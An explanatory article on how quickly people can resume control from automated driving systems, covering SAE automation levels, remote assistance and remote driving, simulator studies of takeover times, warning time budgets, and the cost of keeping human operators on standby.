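# Human takeover in long automated drives: how fast people can resume control, and what it costs to keep them available

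## What it means for a human to be able to take over

Human takeover is the transfer of driving from an automated driving system to a person during a trip. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle and monitors the road. The person may sit in the driver's seat or at a desk in another city. People remain part of the design because present systems cannot handle every traffic situation that a human driver can. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers and practitioners agree on this limitation. Private cars, robotaxis (driverless taxis) and long-haul trucks all raise the question of who takes over and how fast. The question also concerns regulators. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving,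 according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### One motorway drive, five people who might step in

A 400-kilometre automated motorway drive might include three problems. Early on, roadworks have removed the lane markings. Halfway, a large, dark object lies in the lane. Near the end, one of the car's radar sensors fails.

If the car has a Level 2 system (the levels, from 0 to 5, describe who drives), the driver must watch the road for all 400 kilometres. The system keeps the car in its lane and maintains the distance to the car ahead, but it recognises only some hazards, so the driver has to spot the missing markings and the dark object and act without waiting for a warning. For this reason, UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance leaves responsibility with the driver. Companies that test more advanced systems put a trained employee, the safety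 driver, in much the same position.

In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat may watch a film. Before roadworks, the system issues a takeover request, the signal that the person must drive, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person puts the film away. The system brakes for objects by itself. If its radar fails, it slows down and issues a takeover request. The person must also react to a failure that anyone on board would feel, such as a burst tyre, even without a request.

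A Level 4 system can drive within set conditions without a human ready to take over, but it can still get stuck when there is no driver in the car. It may then need remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it information or advice while the system continues to do the driving. For example, the system might stop short of a dark object and send pictures to a remote adviser, who sees that it is an empty bag and tells the system to drive over it. At roadworks, the adviser might mark out a new path for the system to follow. Both cases are based on examples in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for engineers in the field.

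After the radar failure, the car may instead pull onto the hard shoulder and stop, and a remote driver may then take it to a depot, steering, braking and accelerating over a data link. If the car has no usable wheel or pedals, the people inside can intervene only by demanding a stop, for instance by pulling an emergency lever. The system then selects whether to stop on the shoulder or in its own lane.

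SAE International assigns a level to each feature rather than to the vehicle, so a single car may offer several of these arrangements on one trip. An owner might supervise on the slip road, read on the motorway, and get out before the car parks itself.

### The driving task and the levels

The driving task, called the "dynamic driving task" in the technical literature, covers steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It doesn't include the strategic choices of whether to travel, when, and by which route, so a passenger who changes the destination has not taken over any of the driving. The SAE levels divide the task as follows.

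| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | When the system fails or reaches its limits | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person does one, system the other | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
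| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

A system's operating conditions (its "operational design domain") are the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the manufacturer designed it to drive. They can be as narrow as slow motorway traffic in fair weather, and conditions can change during a drive. A Level 3 system that depends on visible lane lines may get through a short faded stretch by using its map and following the car ahead, but issue a takeover request when a longer stretch begins. Because operating conditions differ so much, a higher level does not mean a more capable machine. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder task.

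A level records how the manufacturer intends to divide the work between the person and the system. SAE International states that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, and that the scheme imposes no requirements on anyone. Under this scheme, the system still relies on a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep. A buyer can learn from the level what the person is supposed to do, but experiments are needed to find out whether people can do it. The 2021 edition of the SAE scheme is still current, though its ISO counterpart, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

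### From the request to the stop

Takeover time runs from the takeover request, which regulations call a transition demand, to the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. Some researchers use an earlier endpoint, when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, prefer the first conscious input, which experimenters generally identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10 per cent. The choice matters because drivers can put their hands back on the wheel almost by reflex, before they have understood the situation.

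The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the system can no longer drive safely. Speed and sensor range limit it. At 120 km/h a car covers about 33 metres a second, so a system that first detects unmapped roadworks 300 metres ahead can offer roughly nine seconds, and more only by slowing down. Alert drivers in experiments usually make their first input within a few seconds, but that input only begins the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues therefore propose setting the budget as a sum:

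time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The prediction would vary with the driver and the situation, because a time budget equal to the average takeover time would be too short for slower drivers.

Takeover quality is how well a person drives after resuming control, which researchers assess with measures such as collisions, lane keeping and harsh braking. A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly. Takeover quality depends heavily on situation awareness, which means knowing what is around the vehicle and what is about to happen. A driver who looks up from a film has to rebuild that awareness.

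If nobody answers the request, or nobody is on board to answer, the remaining option is a safe stop, in which the vehicle halts itself at low risk. Regulations call the end state a minimal risk condition. The risk is low only compared with driving on, since the car may stop in a lane of moving traffic rather than on the hard shoulder. The ability to make a safe stop separates Level 4 from Level 3 in SAE International's scheme. A Level 3 system may manage one where there is a clear shoulder but not elsewhere, while a Level 4 system must be able to make one whenever necessary, except in a catastrophe such as the loss of both main and backup power. Some vehicles have a cruder function for such cases that simply halts them in their path.

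*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers Level 3 systems on motorways, goes further than the definition by requiring the car to stop itself if the driver does not respond.

### Three designs behind one phrase

"A human can take over" may mean that the human is free to take over at any time, that the human must take over when asked, or that the vehicle never needs the human for safety but can benefit from some help. The quickest way to tell which meaning applies to a manufacturer's vehicle is to ask what happens if the human does nothing.

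Takeover at will means the person may take control but does not have to. The vehicle needs a steering wheel, pedals and a way to tell deliberate input from an accidental knock. Level 2 and Level 3 systems release control immediately. SAE International's reason for requiring this at Level 3 is that the person may feel a broken suspension part that the system does not monitor. At Level 4, the manufacturer may build in a delay. A car halfway round a tight bend can hand over gradually as the person steers more firmly, and a car in a high-speed convoy can leave the convoy first, because a human may be unable to drive safely with such small gaps. Designers may also leave out takeover altogether, on the grounds that an unprepared person grabbing the wheel adds to the risk of a crash. Even at Level 3, the United Nations rule lets the system weaken or suppress a driver's input that would cause an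 imminent collision.

Takeover on request, the Level 3 design, depends most on the person. If the person does not respond, the vehicle loses the fallback its designers counted on. So besides the controls, the vehicle needs sensors that detect its own limits early, warnings that a distracted person will notice, and a camera or other monitor that checks whether anyone is fit to respond. Under Regulation No. 157, the system must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also warn the driver if it has not detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a conscious head movement, in the last 30 seconds. When it issues a takeover request, the built-in screens must stop showing the film. These checks can detect an empty seat or closed eyes, but they are weaker evidence that the person is aware of the surrounding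 traffic, such as a lorry alongside.

SAE International expects the Level 3 user to be receptive but not to monitor the road, and compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having watched it. The comparison is fair for noticing, but taking over can require more precision than leaving a building usually does, such as when the driver has to place the car between two others at 120 km/h.

A vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat may rely on a remote person to take over on request, in which case its safety also depends on the data link. SAE International classes such a system as Level 3, even if it relies on that person only occasionally. A robotaxi that cannot stop safely unless a remote worker responds is therefore not Level 4, even if it is advertised as Level 4.

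In the remaining design, if the human does nothing, the vehicle stops safely and the passengers are delayed. The vehicle needs no steering wheel or pedals, but it does need backup power and computing, and the ability to stop by itself at any point within its operating conditions. If there is remote help, it also needs a data link and a safe response when the link drops.

### Adviser or driver

Shi and colleagues distinguish remote assistance from remote driving by where the remote person's input enters the vehicle's software. They divide the software into three stages, in which it senses the surroundings, plans a path, and acts through steering, throttle and brakes. If the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, the system still does the driving and the person is assisting. If it goes to the controllers or actuators of the acting stage, the person is driving. The two can look identical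 to the operator, who might use a wheel and pedals for either. For example, an operator might turn the wheel to show that a shadow is harmless, and the software could take that as information about the shadow without turning the car's own wheels.

A remote driver must watch continuously, and latency affects every steering correction because each one passes through the communication link. Latency is the delay in that link, measured either one way or for the whole loop from camera to screen to wheel. Besides good video, the vehicle may need extra cameras, a speed limit that depends on how close other objects are, and software that blocks steering inputs likely to cause a collision. A remote adviser can usually take longer to respond when the vehicle is standing still.

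Assistance can still create safety duties, though. Suppose the adviser tells the system that an area it had treated as blocked is clear. Following that advice may take the vehicle outside its operating conditions, where it can no longer avoid collisions reliably. Shi and colleagues hold that the adviser, whom the vehicle did not need for safety before, must then keep watching.

Official definitions differ on what separates remote driving from remote assistance. The British standards body BSI (2023) counts even watching the road from afar as remote driving if it is done "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". On Shi and colleagues' test, someone who watches and can only order a stop would be assisting. A 2022 European Union regulation, quoted by the French transport directorate DGITM (2024), provides for a "remote intervention operator" who may help but may not drive.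 A proposed UN text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* uses "remote intervention" for support with tactical functions while the system performs the entire driving task. The same job could therefore count as driving in one country and assistance in another, so a company's statement that it employs no remote drivers means little unless the company defines the term.

### The price of a human who is rarely needed

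The less often a vehicle needs a human, the less ready that human is, and the more each intervention costs to keep available.

If a remote worker on standby costs *w* per hour and supports *n* vehicles, each needing *r* interventions per hour, then each intervention costs *w*/(*nr*). With invented figures, a worker who costs $40 an hour and looks after one vehicle that needs help every two hours costs $80 per intervention. If engineers make the system a hundred times better, the figure rises to $8,000, because the worker still costs $40 an hour but intervenes only once every 200 hours. Assigning 20 vehicles to the worker brings the cost down to $400, but two of them may need help at once. That risk is tolerable if a vehicle can stop safely and wait. Sharing a worker is much more dangerous when the vehicle needs a response within seconds. In a private car, the owner stands by without a wage,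 but has to stay awake and in the driver's seat.

The claim about drivers' readiness needs evidence. Liang and colleagues found that takeover outcomes improve when the time budget exceeds the predicted takeover time, but worsen when the budget is unnecessarily long. They warn that too long a budget can reduce alertness, and cite work suggesting that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. These findings concern the seconds after a warning, so they only indirectly support a claim about drivers who have had nothing to do for three hours.

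Several kinds of evidence bear on how steep the trade-off is. Theories of attention explain why standing by is hard, but they don't give a takeover time in seconds. Simulator experiments measure takeover times in emergencies that nobody would stage on a public road, but the participants know they cannot get hurt, and Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially. Road observation and crash reports record real behaviour, although crash investigators see the takeovers that failed and seldom know how many succeeded. Remote-driving experiments can isolate the effects of latency and of a narrow camera view. Company and regulatory records can show how often working fleets call for help, if the reader knows what the company counts as a call. Legal requirements set the minimum a manufacturer must provide, which may not be enough. Staffing and cost models use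 call rates and wages to calculate vehicles per operator, so an error in the call rate carries over to the result.

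## Why standing by is hard, and how much warning a driver needs

People stood by to take over from automatic machinery in power stations and chemical plants long before they did so in cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on those control rooms and on aircraft cockpits to argue that automation can make the remaining human job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. Those remaining tasks tend to be the abnormal cases, which the operator now handles with less practice and less knowledge of what the plant is doing.

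Bainbridge described monitoring an automated plant as a "very boring but very responsible" job. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for months may handle the controls like a novice. The loss shows when something has gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. Operators who only watch also lose track of the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must step in at once has to act on very little information. The operator can't make up for this by watching closely all day, because attention to a display on which almost nothing happens fails after about half an hour.

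The argument applies only partly to cars. Someone who uses automation on the motorway and drives by hand everywhere else keeps most of their steering skill. But a driver who has watched a film for twenty minutes knows as little about the surrounding traffic as an operator who has just walked in knows about the plant, and has seconds to catch up. Bainbridge accepted manual intervention where the process could run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. She held that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. By that standard, a Level 3 car must deal with sudden hazards by itself and hand over only the problems it can detect well in advance.

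### Can monitoring and training restore attention?

Two proposed remedies are cameras that check whether a driver is attentive and training that supplies the missing practice. Bainbridge's paper already mentions a proposal for computers to track operators' eye movements, and it recommends regular sessions of manual control or simulator practice. Strauch (2017), in a paper also called *Ironies of Automation*, judged the problems still unresolved more than three decades later, despite the research and accident investigations in between.

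There is fairly good evidence that monitoring drivers can help predict how they will respond to a takeover request. For *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) filmed the eyes of 89 people in a simulator at the carmaker Daimler while they typed messages or searched the internet on the car's central screen. The researchers grouped them by how often they looked at the screen, and their longest spell without looking at the road, in the last minute before an emergency takeover request. In the least attentive group, the longest spell averaged 44 seconds. Those drivers braked about 0.7 seconds later than the most attentive group, and 45 per cent of them crashed, compared with 15 per cent. The researchers had designed the emergency to provoke collisions, so the crash rates are a poor guide to ordinary takeovers, but the difference between the groups suggests that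 a camera can identify drivers who will respond late.

Restoring drivers' attention is harder. The car could insist on regular glances at the road, but a driver can look without taking anything in. Bainbridge noted that operators told to log instrument readings can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. Frequent prompts would also defeat the purpose of a Level 3 system. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), Britain's law reform bodies decided that users need not watch the road, because otherwise the feature would have little appeal. In their review, Liang and colleagues rate eye cameras as strong predictors of delayed responses, though sensitive to lighting and obstructions, and consider heart-rate and similar sensors less proven. A car can use such signals to issue its takeover request earlier when the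 driver is distracted, which is a more modest aim than keeping the driver attentive.

Practice also helps. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues report that people took over faster if they had already done so once in the same experiment. But practice on easy cases may mislead drivers. Zeeb and colleagues gave their drivers two practice takeovers with 12 seconds' warning before an emergency that allowed about half that, and they suspect the longer warnings in practice contributed to the crashes. Training also cannot cover faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Car owners, unlike airline pilots, have no one to schedule simulator sessions for them.

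Monitoring and training can shorten a takeover and identify the drivers least ready for one, but a driver asked to take over still needs time to find out where the other vehicles are.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is doing a word puzzle in a magazine when the car sounds a takeover request because the right-hand lane is closed ahead. She has to notice the sound and recognise it as a request to drive. She stops the puzzle, which may mean capping a pen and finding somewhere to put the magazine. She looks up and puts her hands back on the wheel and her feet back on the pedals. She then has to work out which lane is closed, how far off the closure is, and whether the van behind is gaining on her. She decides whether to brake or change lanes, and acts.

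These steps overlap. Zeeb and colleagues describe reaching for the controls and making sense of the traffic as parallel processes, since they draw on different resources. Reaching is almost a reflex, because the wheel is always in the same place and a driver can grasp it without knowing anything about the road. Understanding the traffic takes several glances, and judging whether a van is gaining takes more than an instant because the driver must see its position change. The simulator results fit this account. Drivers first touched the wheel after about 1.1 seconds on average, however absorbed they had been in the screen, and distraction affected only their braking. The screen needed little handling, so holding a tablet or a sandwich would presumably delay the hands too.

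*Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, by Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, describes another simulator experiment, with 60 people. Among drivers absorbed in a tablet game, 90 per cent had switched the automation off within 7 to 8 seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds before 90 per cent had looked at a mirror and the speedometer. Some drivers were therefore steering at motorway speed before they had checked what was behind them. Only part of the delay is due to automation, because people who had been driving by hand also took a while to make those glances. The distracted drivers took up to 5 seconds longer. The Department for Transport's 97 participants also seldom checked their mirrors after a request to take over, and some carried on with a phone task after they had begun to drive.

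A full picture of the traffic takes even longer to form. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched clips of a three-lane road and then reconstructed the vehicles' positions. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and at least 20 seconds to judge relative speeds. Drivers rarely need to know where every vehicle is, so these figures are better read as the time needed for a thorough understanding than as the minimum for safety.

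### How far the car travels meanwhile

At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second, so a 10-second warning has to begin about 360 metres before the hazard. The last column below assumes sensors that can identify a hazard from 250 metres away.

| Speed | Metres per second | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Time to cover 250 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 16.7 | 167 m | 15.0 s |
| 100 km/h | 27.8 | 278 m | 9.0 s |
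| 130 km/h | 36.1 | 361 m | 6.9 s |

At 130 km/h the sensors alone give less than 7 seconds. The usable time is shorter if the car has to keep some distance from the hazard. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* gives the formula:

time budget = (distance to hazard − safety distance) / speed

With a safety distance of 50 metres, the 6.9 seconds shrink to 5.5.

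Longer warnings need information from beyond the sensors' range. A map or traffic service that reports roadworks two kilometres ahead gives a car at 130 km/h about 55 seconds' notice, if someone has entered the roadworks correctly. Motorway exits are easier to warn about because the car knows the route. These services can't warn of an obstacle that has only just appeared, such as a mattress that has fallen off a van.

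For the mattress, the car has to make time by slowing down. If it brakes steadily from the moment of the request, the distance it covers is:

distance = speed × time − ½ × deceleration × time²

If a car travelling at 130 km/h brakes firmly but not violently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, it takes about 11.5 seconds to cover 250 metres instead of 6.9, and arrives at roughly 26 km/h. Braking at 1 metre per second squared adds less than a second. Braking also adds little time when the hazard is already close. Zeeb and colleagues' simulated car braked at the stronger rate from 120 km/h, which gave the driver 4.9 to 6.6 seconds instead of the 4 to 5 available at constant speed. Braking forces the vehicles behind to slow down too, and the driver takes over a car that is moving more slowly than the traffic around it.

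### Setting the time budget

The time budget is the predicted takeover time plus a buffer for changing lanes or stopping, and for correcting mistakes. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* traces the steering of a novice, an average and a skilled driver through a takeover, and finds that they overshot before their control settled. Bainbridge's novice operators controlled a chemical process in much the same way. The buffer may well be the larger part of the budget. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the budgets recommended in earlier studies and found an average buffer of about 6 seconds, compared with a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

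In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) developed a rule that a car could apply, which adds a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. They asked 57 people, after each of nine simulated takeovers, how much more or less time they would have liked. From the answers they derived a buffer of 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds when it is longer. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.5 seconds would therefore get 8.85 seconds. In that time a car travels about 246 metres at 100 km/h, just within the assumed sensor range, and about 320 metres at 130 km/h, well outside it.

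Oddly, raising the rule's prediction from 2.9 to 3.1 seconds cuts the total budget from 9.25 to 8.4 seconds, so a driver who is predicted to be slower gets less time. The experiment also supports the buffer less firmly than its precise figures imply. Drivers with 5 to 6 seconds to spare made the smoothest manoeuvres, but every request came 7 seconds before the obstacle, so these were the people who had responded within a second or two. They may have been better drivers or had lighter traffic. Only an experiment with varied budgets could show whether slow responders would drive as smoothly with the same 5 to 6 seconds to spare.

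The predicted takeover time matters as much as the buffer added to it, and an average is the wrong prediction to use because takeover times are right-skewed. Most people are fairly quick, nobody can be much quicker than a second or so, and a few are very slow. If 100 hypothetical drivers take 3 seconds on average, a warning equal to that average plus a 5-second buffer gives each of them 8 seconds.

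| Drivers | Takeover time | Time left to complete the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 s | 6 s |
| 30 | 3 s | 5 s |
| 12 | 4 s | 4 s |
| 6 | 6 s | 2 s |
| 2 | 13 s | None: the car reaches the hazard 5 seconds before they act |

The average driver takes over with time to spare, but eight in every hundred have 2 seconds or less left. Two in every hundred do nothing before the car reaches the hazard, which amounts to 200 requests a day for a fleet that issues 10,000. Even the 10 seconds allowed under United Nations rules would be too short for those two. To leave every other driver a full 5 seconds, the car needs to give 11 seconds of warning, or about 400 metres at 130 km/h. Including those two takes 18 seconds, or 650 metres.

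Real drivers can be slower than these. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton criticise the habit of designing for the mean or median driver. Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017) reported that their own participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. Some of that range reflects people who saw no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues report that the mean and the spread of takeover times tend to rise together. A task that slows the average driver by one second may therefore slow the slowest by much more, and a fixed allowance added to the mean will fall short when drivers most need it.

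No warning is long enough for a driver who has fainted, so the designer has to decide what share of drivers the warning should cover and rely on the safe stop for the rest. The right share depends on how safe that stop is. The warning can leave out more slow drivers if the car can reliably pull onto a hard shoulder than if it stops in a live lane.

### Why earlier is not always better

Requests issued as early as possible, to give slow drivers enough time, risk looking like false alarms. At 130 km/h, a request made 30 seconds ahead reaches the driver more than a kilometre before the problem, when the road still looks ordinary. A driver who goes back to watching a film has used up part of the warning time and may be slower to believe the next request. Even a driver who believes the request may feel no urgency. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment on two-stage warnings in which people preferred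 a 7-second interval between the stages and paid more attention to their other task when the interval was 9 seconds.

The case against long time budgets is weaker than the case against short ones. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, an overly long budget mainly reduces comfort and efficiency, while safety stays high. It also mentions a study in which elderly participants preferred 45 seconds of warning to 15. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one group that found the best reactions with 6 seconds of warning and another that found the best situation awareness with 16 to 30. These results are compatible because a driver can react promptly to a warning that is too short for them to understand the traffic.

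Splitting the warning in two avoids much of the problem. The first message announces roadworks in one kilometre but doesn't yet require the driver to take over, so an empty road ahead does not contradict it. The driver can put the tablet away and check the mirrors before the second message, which is the instruction to take control. With a hazard like the fallen mattress, the car has no time to send the first message.

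## Simulator experiments with alert drivers

Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, covers 129 studies, only five of which used a real car. Most experimenters also keep the drives short, so the participants are awake and fairly fresh, and researchers need separate experiments to study tired drivers.

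### One experiment from start to finish

The 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology is typical. A participant sits in a fixed simulator whose three screens show the view through the windscreen and side windows. After ten minutes of practice, the simulated car drives itself at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway while she follows a blue box that changes position on a display. In the hardest version, she presses a button whenever the box returns to where it was two steps earlier, which occupies her memory as well as her eyes.

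Between 30 and 60 seconds into the automated drive, the driver hears three beeps and sees "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. A collision blocks the lane seven seconds ahead. She must stop her task, pass the collision on the left and return to the right-hand lane. The simulator records her takeover time, hardest braking, largest steering angle and minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's closing speed, so a low minimum means a near miss. Afterwards she rates how satisfied she was with her driving and how much she feared an accident. She does this nine times, once for each combination of three levels of task difficulty and three levels of traffic. The order varies between participants so that practice does not favour any one combination.

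Other experiments vary the task, the alarm or the definition of a takeover. In *Highly automated driving*, a Level 3 simulator experiment, drivers read a text on a side screen and had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. Because a button press counted as a takeover, the times are not directly comparable with those from Delft.

### Average takeover times and what changes them

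Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, from 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. The tasks varied widely. In one experiment, people only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared and took 0.87 seconds on average, while people given a 60-second countdown in another took nearly 20 seconds. More than half of the 520 conditions were urgent, usually with a collision eight seconds away or less, so the overall mean partly reflects what researchers have chosen to test.

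Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to separate the effects of the different factors. The model's reference case is a Level 3 driver who is doing a visual task on a fixed screen and hears an alarm in an urgent situation with no other traffic nearby. The table gives the model's estimates for this case and for cases that differ from it in one respect.

| Situation | Estimated mean takeover time |
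|---|---|
| Reference case | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 instead of Level 3 | 1.62 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Device held in the hand | 2.71 s |
| Other traffic to take into account | 2.58 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| Alarm without sound | 2.66 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The effects multiply in this model. A handheld device multiplies the time by 1.26, low urgency by 1.59 and other traffic by 1.20:

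2.15 × 1.26 × 1.59 × 1.20 ≈ 5.2 seconds

A driver holding a phone in traffic, with no emergency, would therefore take more than twice as long as the driver in the reference case.

Urgency has the largest effect on takeover time. In studies that compared a short and a long time budget, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the long one. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before they act. But part of the difference may come from the measurement, because a takeover time of eight seconds is impossible with a five-second budget, and averages usually exclude drivers who never react. The effect also seems to level off as budgets get longer. In an experiment included in the review by Liang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h. Drivers took 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively.

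In within-study comparisons, holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task on a fixed screen added 0.29 seconds. Zhang's team had found in another experiment that drivers take longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to perceive and understand the alarm. The team recommends that manufacturers forbid handheld devices wherever a takeover may be urgent, and suggests a mounted display as a safer choice.

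People were about a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Most of the 129 studies tested each person under several conditions, so their averages come partly from practised drivers. A car owner who gets one takeover request every few months may be slower.

The evidence on age is less clear. Six studies compared younger and older drivers directly, in one case with average ages of 20 and 70, and together showed no consistent difference. Studies with older participants reported longer times, but they may have differed in other ways, since companies with expensive simulators tend to recruit middle-aged people and universities recruit students. Older drivers react more slowly in simple tests, but they may compensate by becoming less absorbed in the other task or by taking over promptly even when there is no hurry. Individual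 experiments disagree. In one experiment listed in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones took 3.61, while in another the two groups hardly differed.

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis disagree with Zhang's team on traffic. Their more recent *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, summarised by the Athens road-safety site NRSO, combines 51 studies and links heavier traffic to shorter takeover times, perhaps because traffic keeps drivers more attentive. Comparing studies can mislead here, because experimenters who add traffic may change other things too. In a single experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), also tabulated by Liang's team, young drivers without a secondary task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. This supports Zhang's result, at least for drivers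 who must find a gap before changing lanes.

### From the first glance to understanding the road

An average gives little idea of how a takeover unfolds or how long slower drivers need. In the German insurers' study, Kuehn and colleagues recorded each step of the takeover for 60 people aged 20 to 76. One group drove by hand, one supervised the automation, one read newspaper articles on a tablet and one played Tetris on it. The simulated car travelled at 120 km/h and issued takeover requests in five motorway situations. The group driving by hand received a warning at the same moments to provide a baseline.

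It took 3 to 4 seconds for 90 per cent of the Tetris players to look at the road, 6 to 7 seconds for 90 per cent to have their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and 7 to 8 seconds for 90 per cent to switch the automation off. In the group that only supervised, 90 per cent had their hands back on the wheel after about 2.5 seconds. Much of the difference is probably the time the players took to put the tablet down, and the researchers note that drivers could avoid part of the delay if they had no separate device.

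Understanding the scene took much longer than reaching for the controls. It took 12 to 15 seconds for 90 per cent of the players to check a mirror and the speedometer, roughly twice the time they needed to switch the system off.

These late glances did not noticeably increase collisions. Critical situations were about as common among people who had driven by hand throughout, and the automation groups braked no later when something happened just after the request. The distracted drivers also drove somewhat more slowly after taking over, which may have compensated for what they had not yet seen. But with 60 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in risk.

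If a driver had not taken over within ten seconds, the car stopped itself, as happened in some cases. Kuehn and colleagues concluded that the warning must last more than eight seconds for at least 90 per cent of drivers to react correctly. Even then, up to one driver in ten would still depend on the safe stop.

### Takeovers without time pressure

Many takeovers need not be urgent. For example, a car approaching its motorway exit can prompt the driver well in advance. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control in non-urgent conditions. Their 26 participants travelled at 70 mph in moderate traffic, either supervising the car or reading a magazine. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a recorded voice told them to resume control or announced that automation was available again. They were instructed to comply only when they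 felt safe doing so.

Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports median response times of 4.57 seconds for supervising drivers and 6.06 seconds for drivers who were reading, compared with a median of 2.47 seconds in the mostly urgent experiments he reviewed. The slowest response, 25.75 seconds, came from a supervising driver who was presumably in no hurry. The slowest reader took 20.99 seconds.

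The results are most useful for planned handovers. Six seconds' warning before a motorway exit would be too short for about half of the usual responses of drivers who were reading. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that a lead time of seven seconds, taken from research on emergencies, could make drivers swerve or brake harshly. These manoeuvres may be acceptable to avoid a crash, but they create a needless hazard at an ordinary exit.

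The experiment may understate how hard it is for a Level 3 driver to take over, because nobody spent more than about 45 seconds away from the controls. Participants also knew that they remained responsible for the car in either mode, so even those who were reading had a reason to keep checking the road.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure takeover quality. Liang and colleagues count 38 indicators in their review, and several are ambiguous. A driver who brakes violently keeps a comfortable time to collision with the obstacle ahead but may be hit from behind. A large movement from the middle of the lane may mean poor control or a well-judged swerve around a stationary car.

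A driver can take over very quickly by braking hard or steering before checking the mirrors. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013), also in the review, drivers given five seconds to take over reacted after 2.10 seconds on average, while those given seven seconds reacted after 2.89. Zhang's team cites it among several experiments that found fast but hazardous responses when time was short. According to NRSO's summary, Sekadakis and Yannis also report that, across studies, shorter takeover times go with stronger braking and sideways acceleration, more variation in lane position and moderately more crashes.

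Urgency could explain this whole correlation, because urgent situations require both a quick response and a hard manoeuvre. The correlation therefore does not show that drivers would be safer if they reacted more slowly. In the Delft experiment, where every driver had the same time budget, those who reacted sooner generally drove more smoothly. Denser traffic led to harder braking, larger steering movements and smaller margins. The memory task reduced the margins too, but had no clear effect on braking or steering. A takeover time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much time the driver had and what was in the next lane.

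Liang and colleagues describe the relation between time budget and outcome as an inverted U, in which takeovers improve with extra time and then get worse once the budget is unnecessarily long. There is good experimental evidence for the improvement, but the decline depends on what counts as a good outcome. If researchers counted only collisions, the curve might flatten instead of falling.

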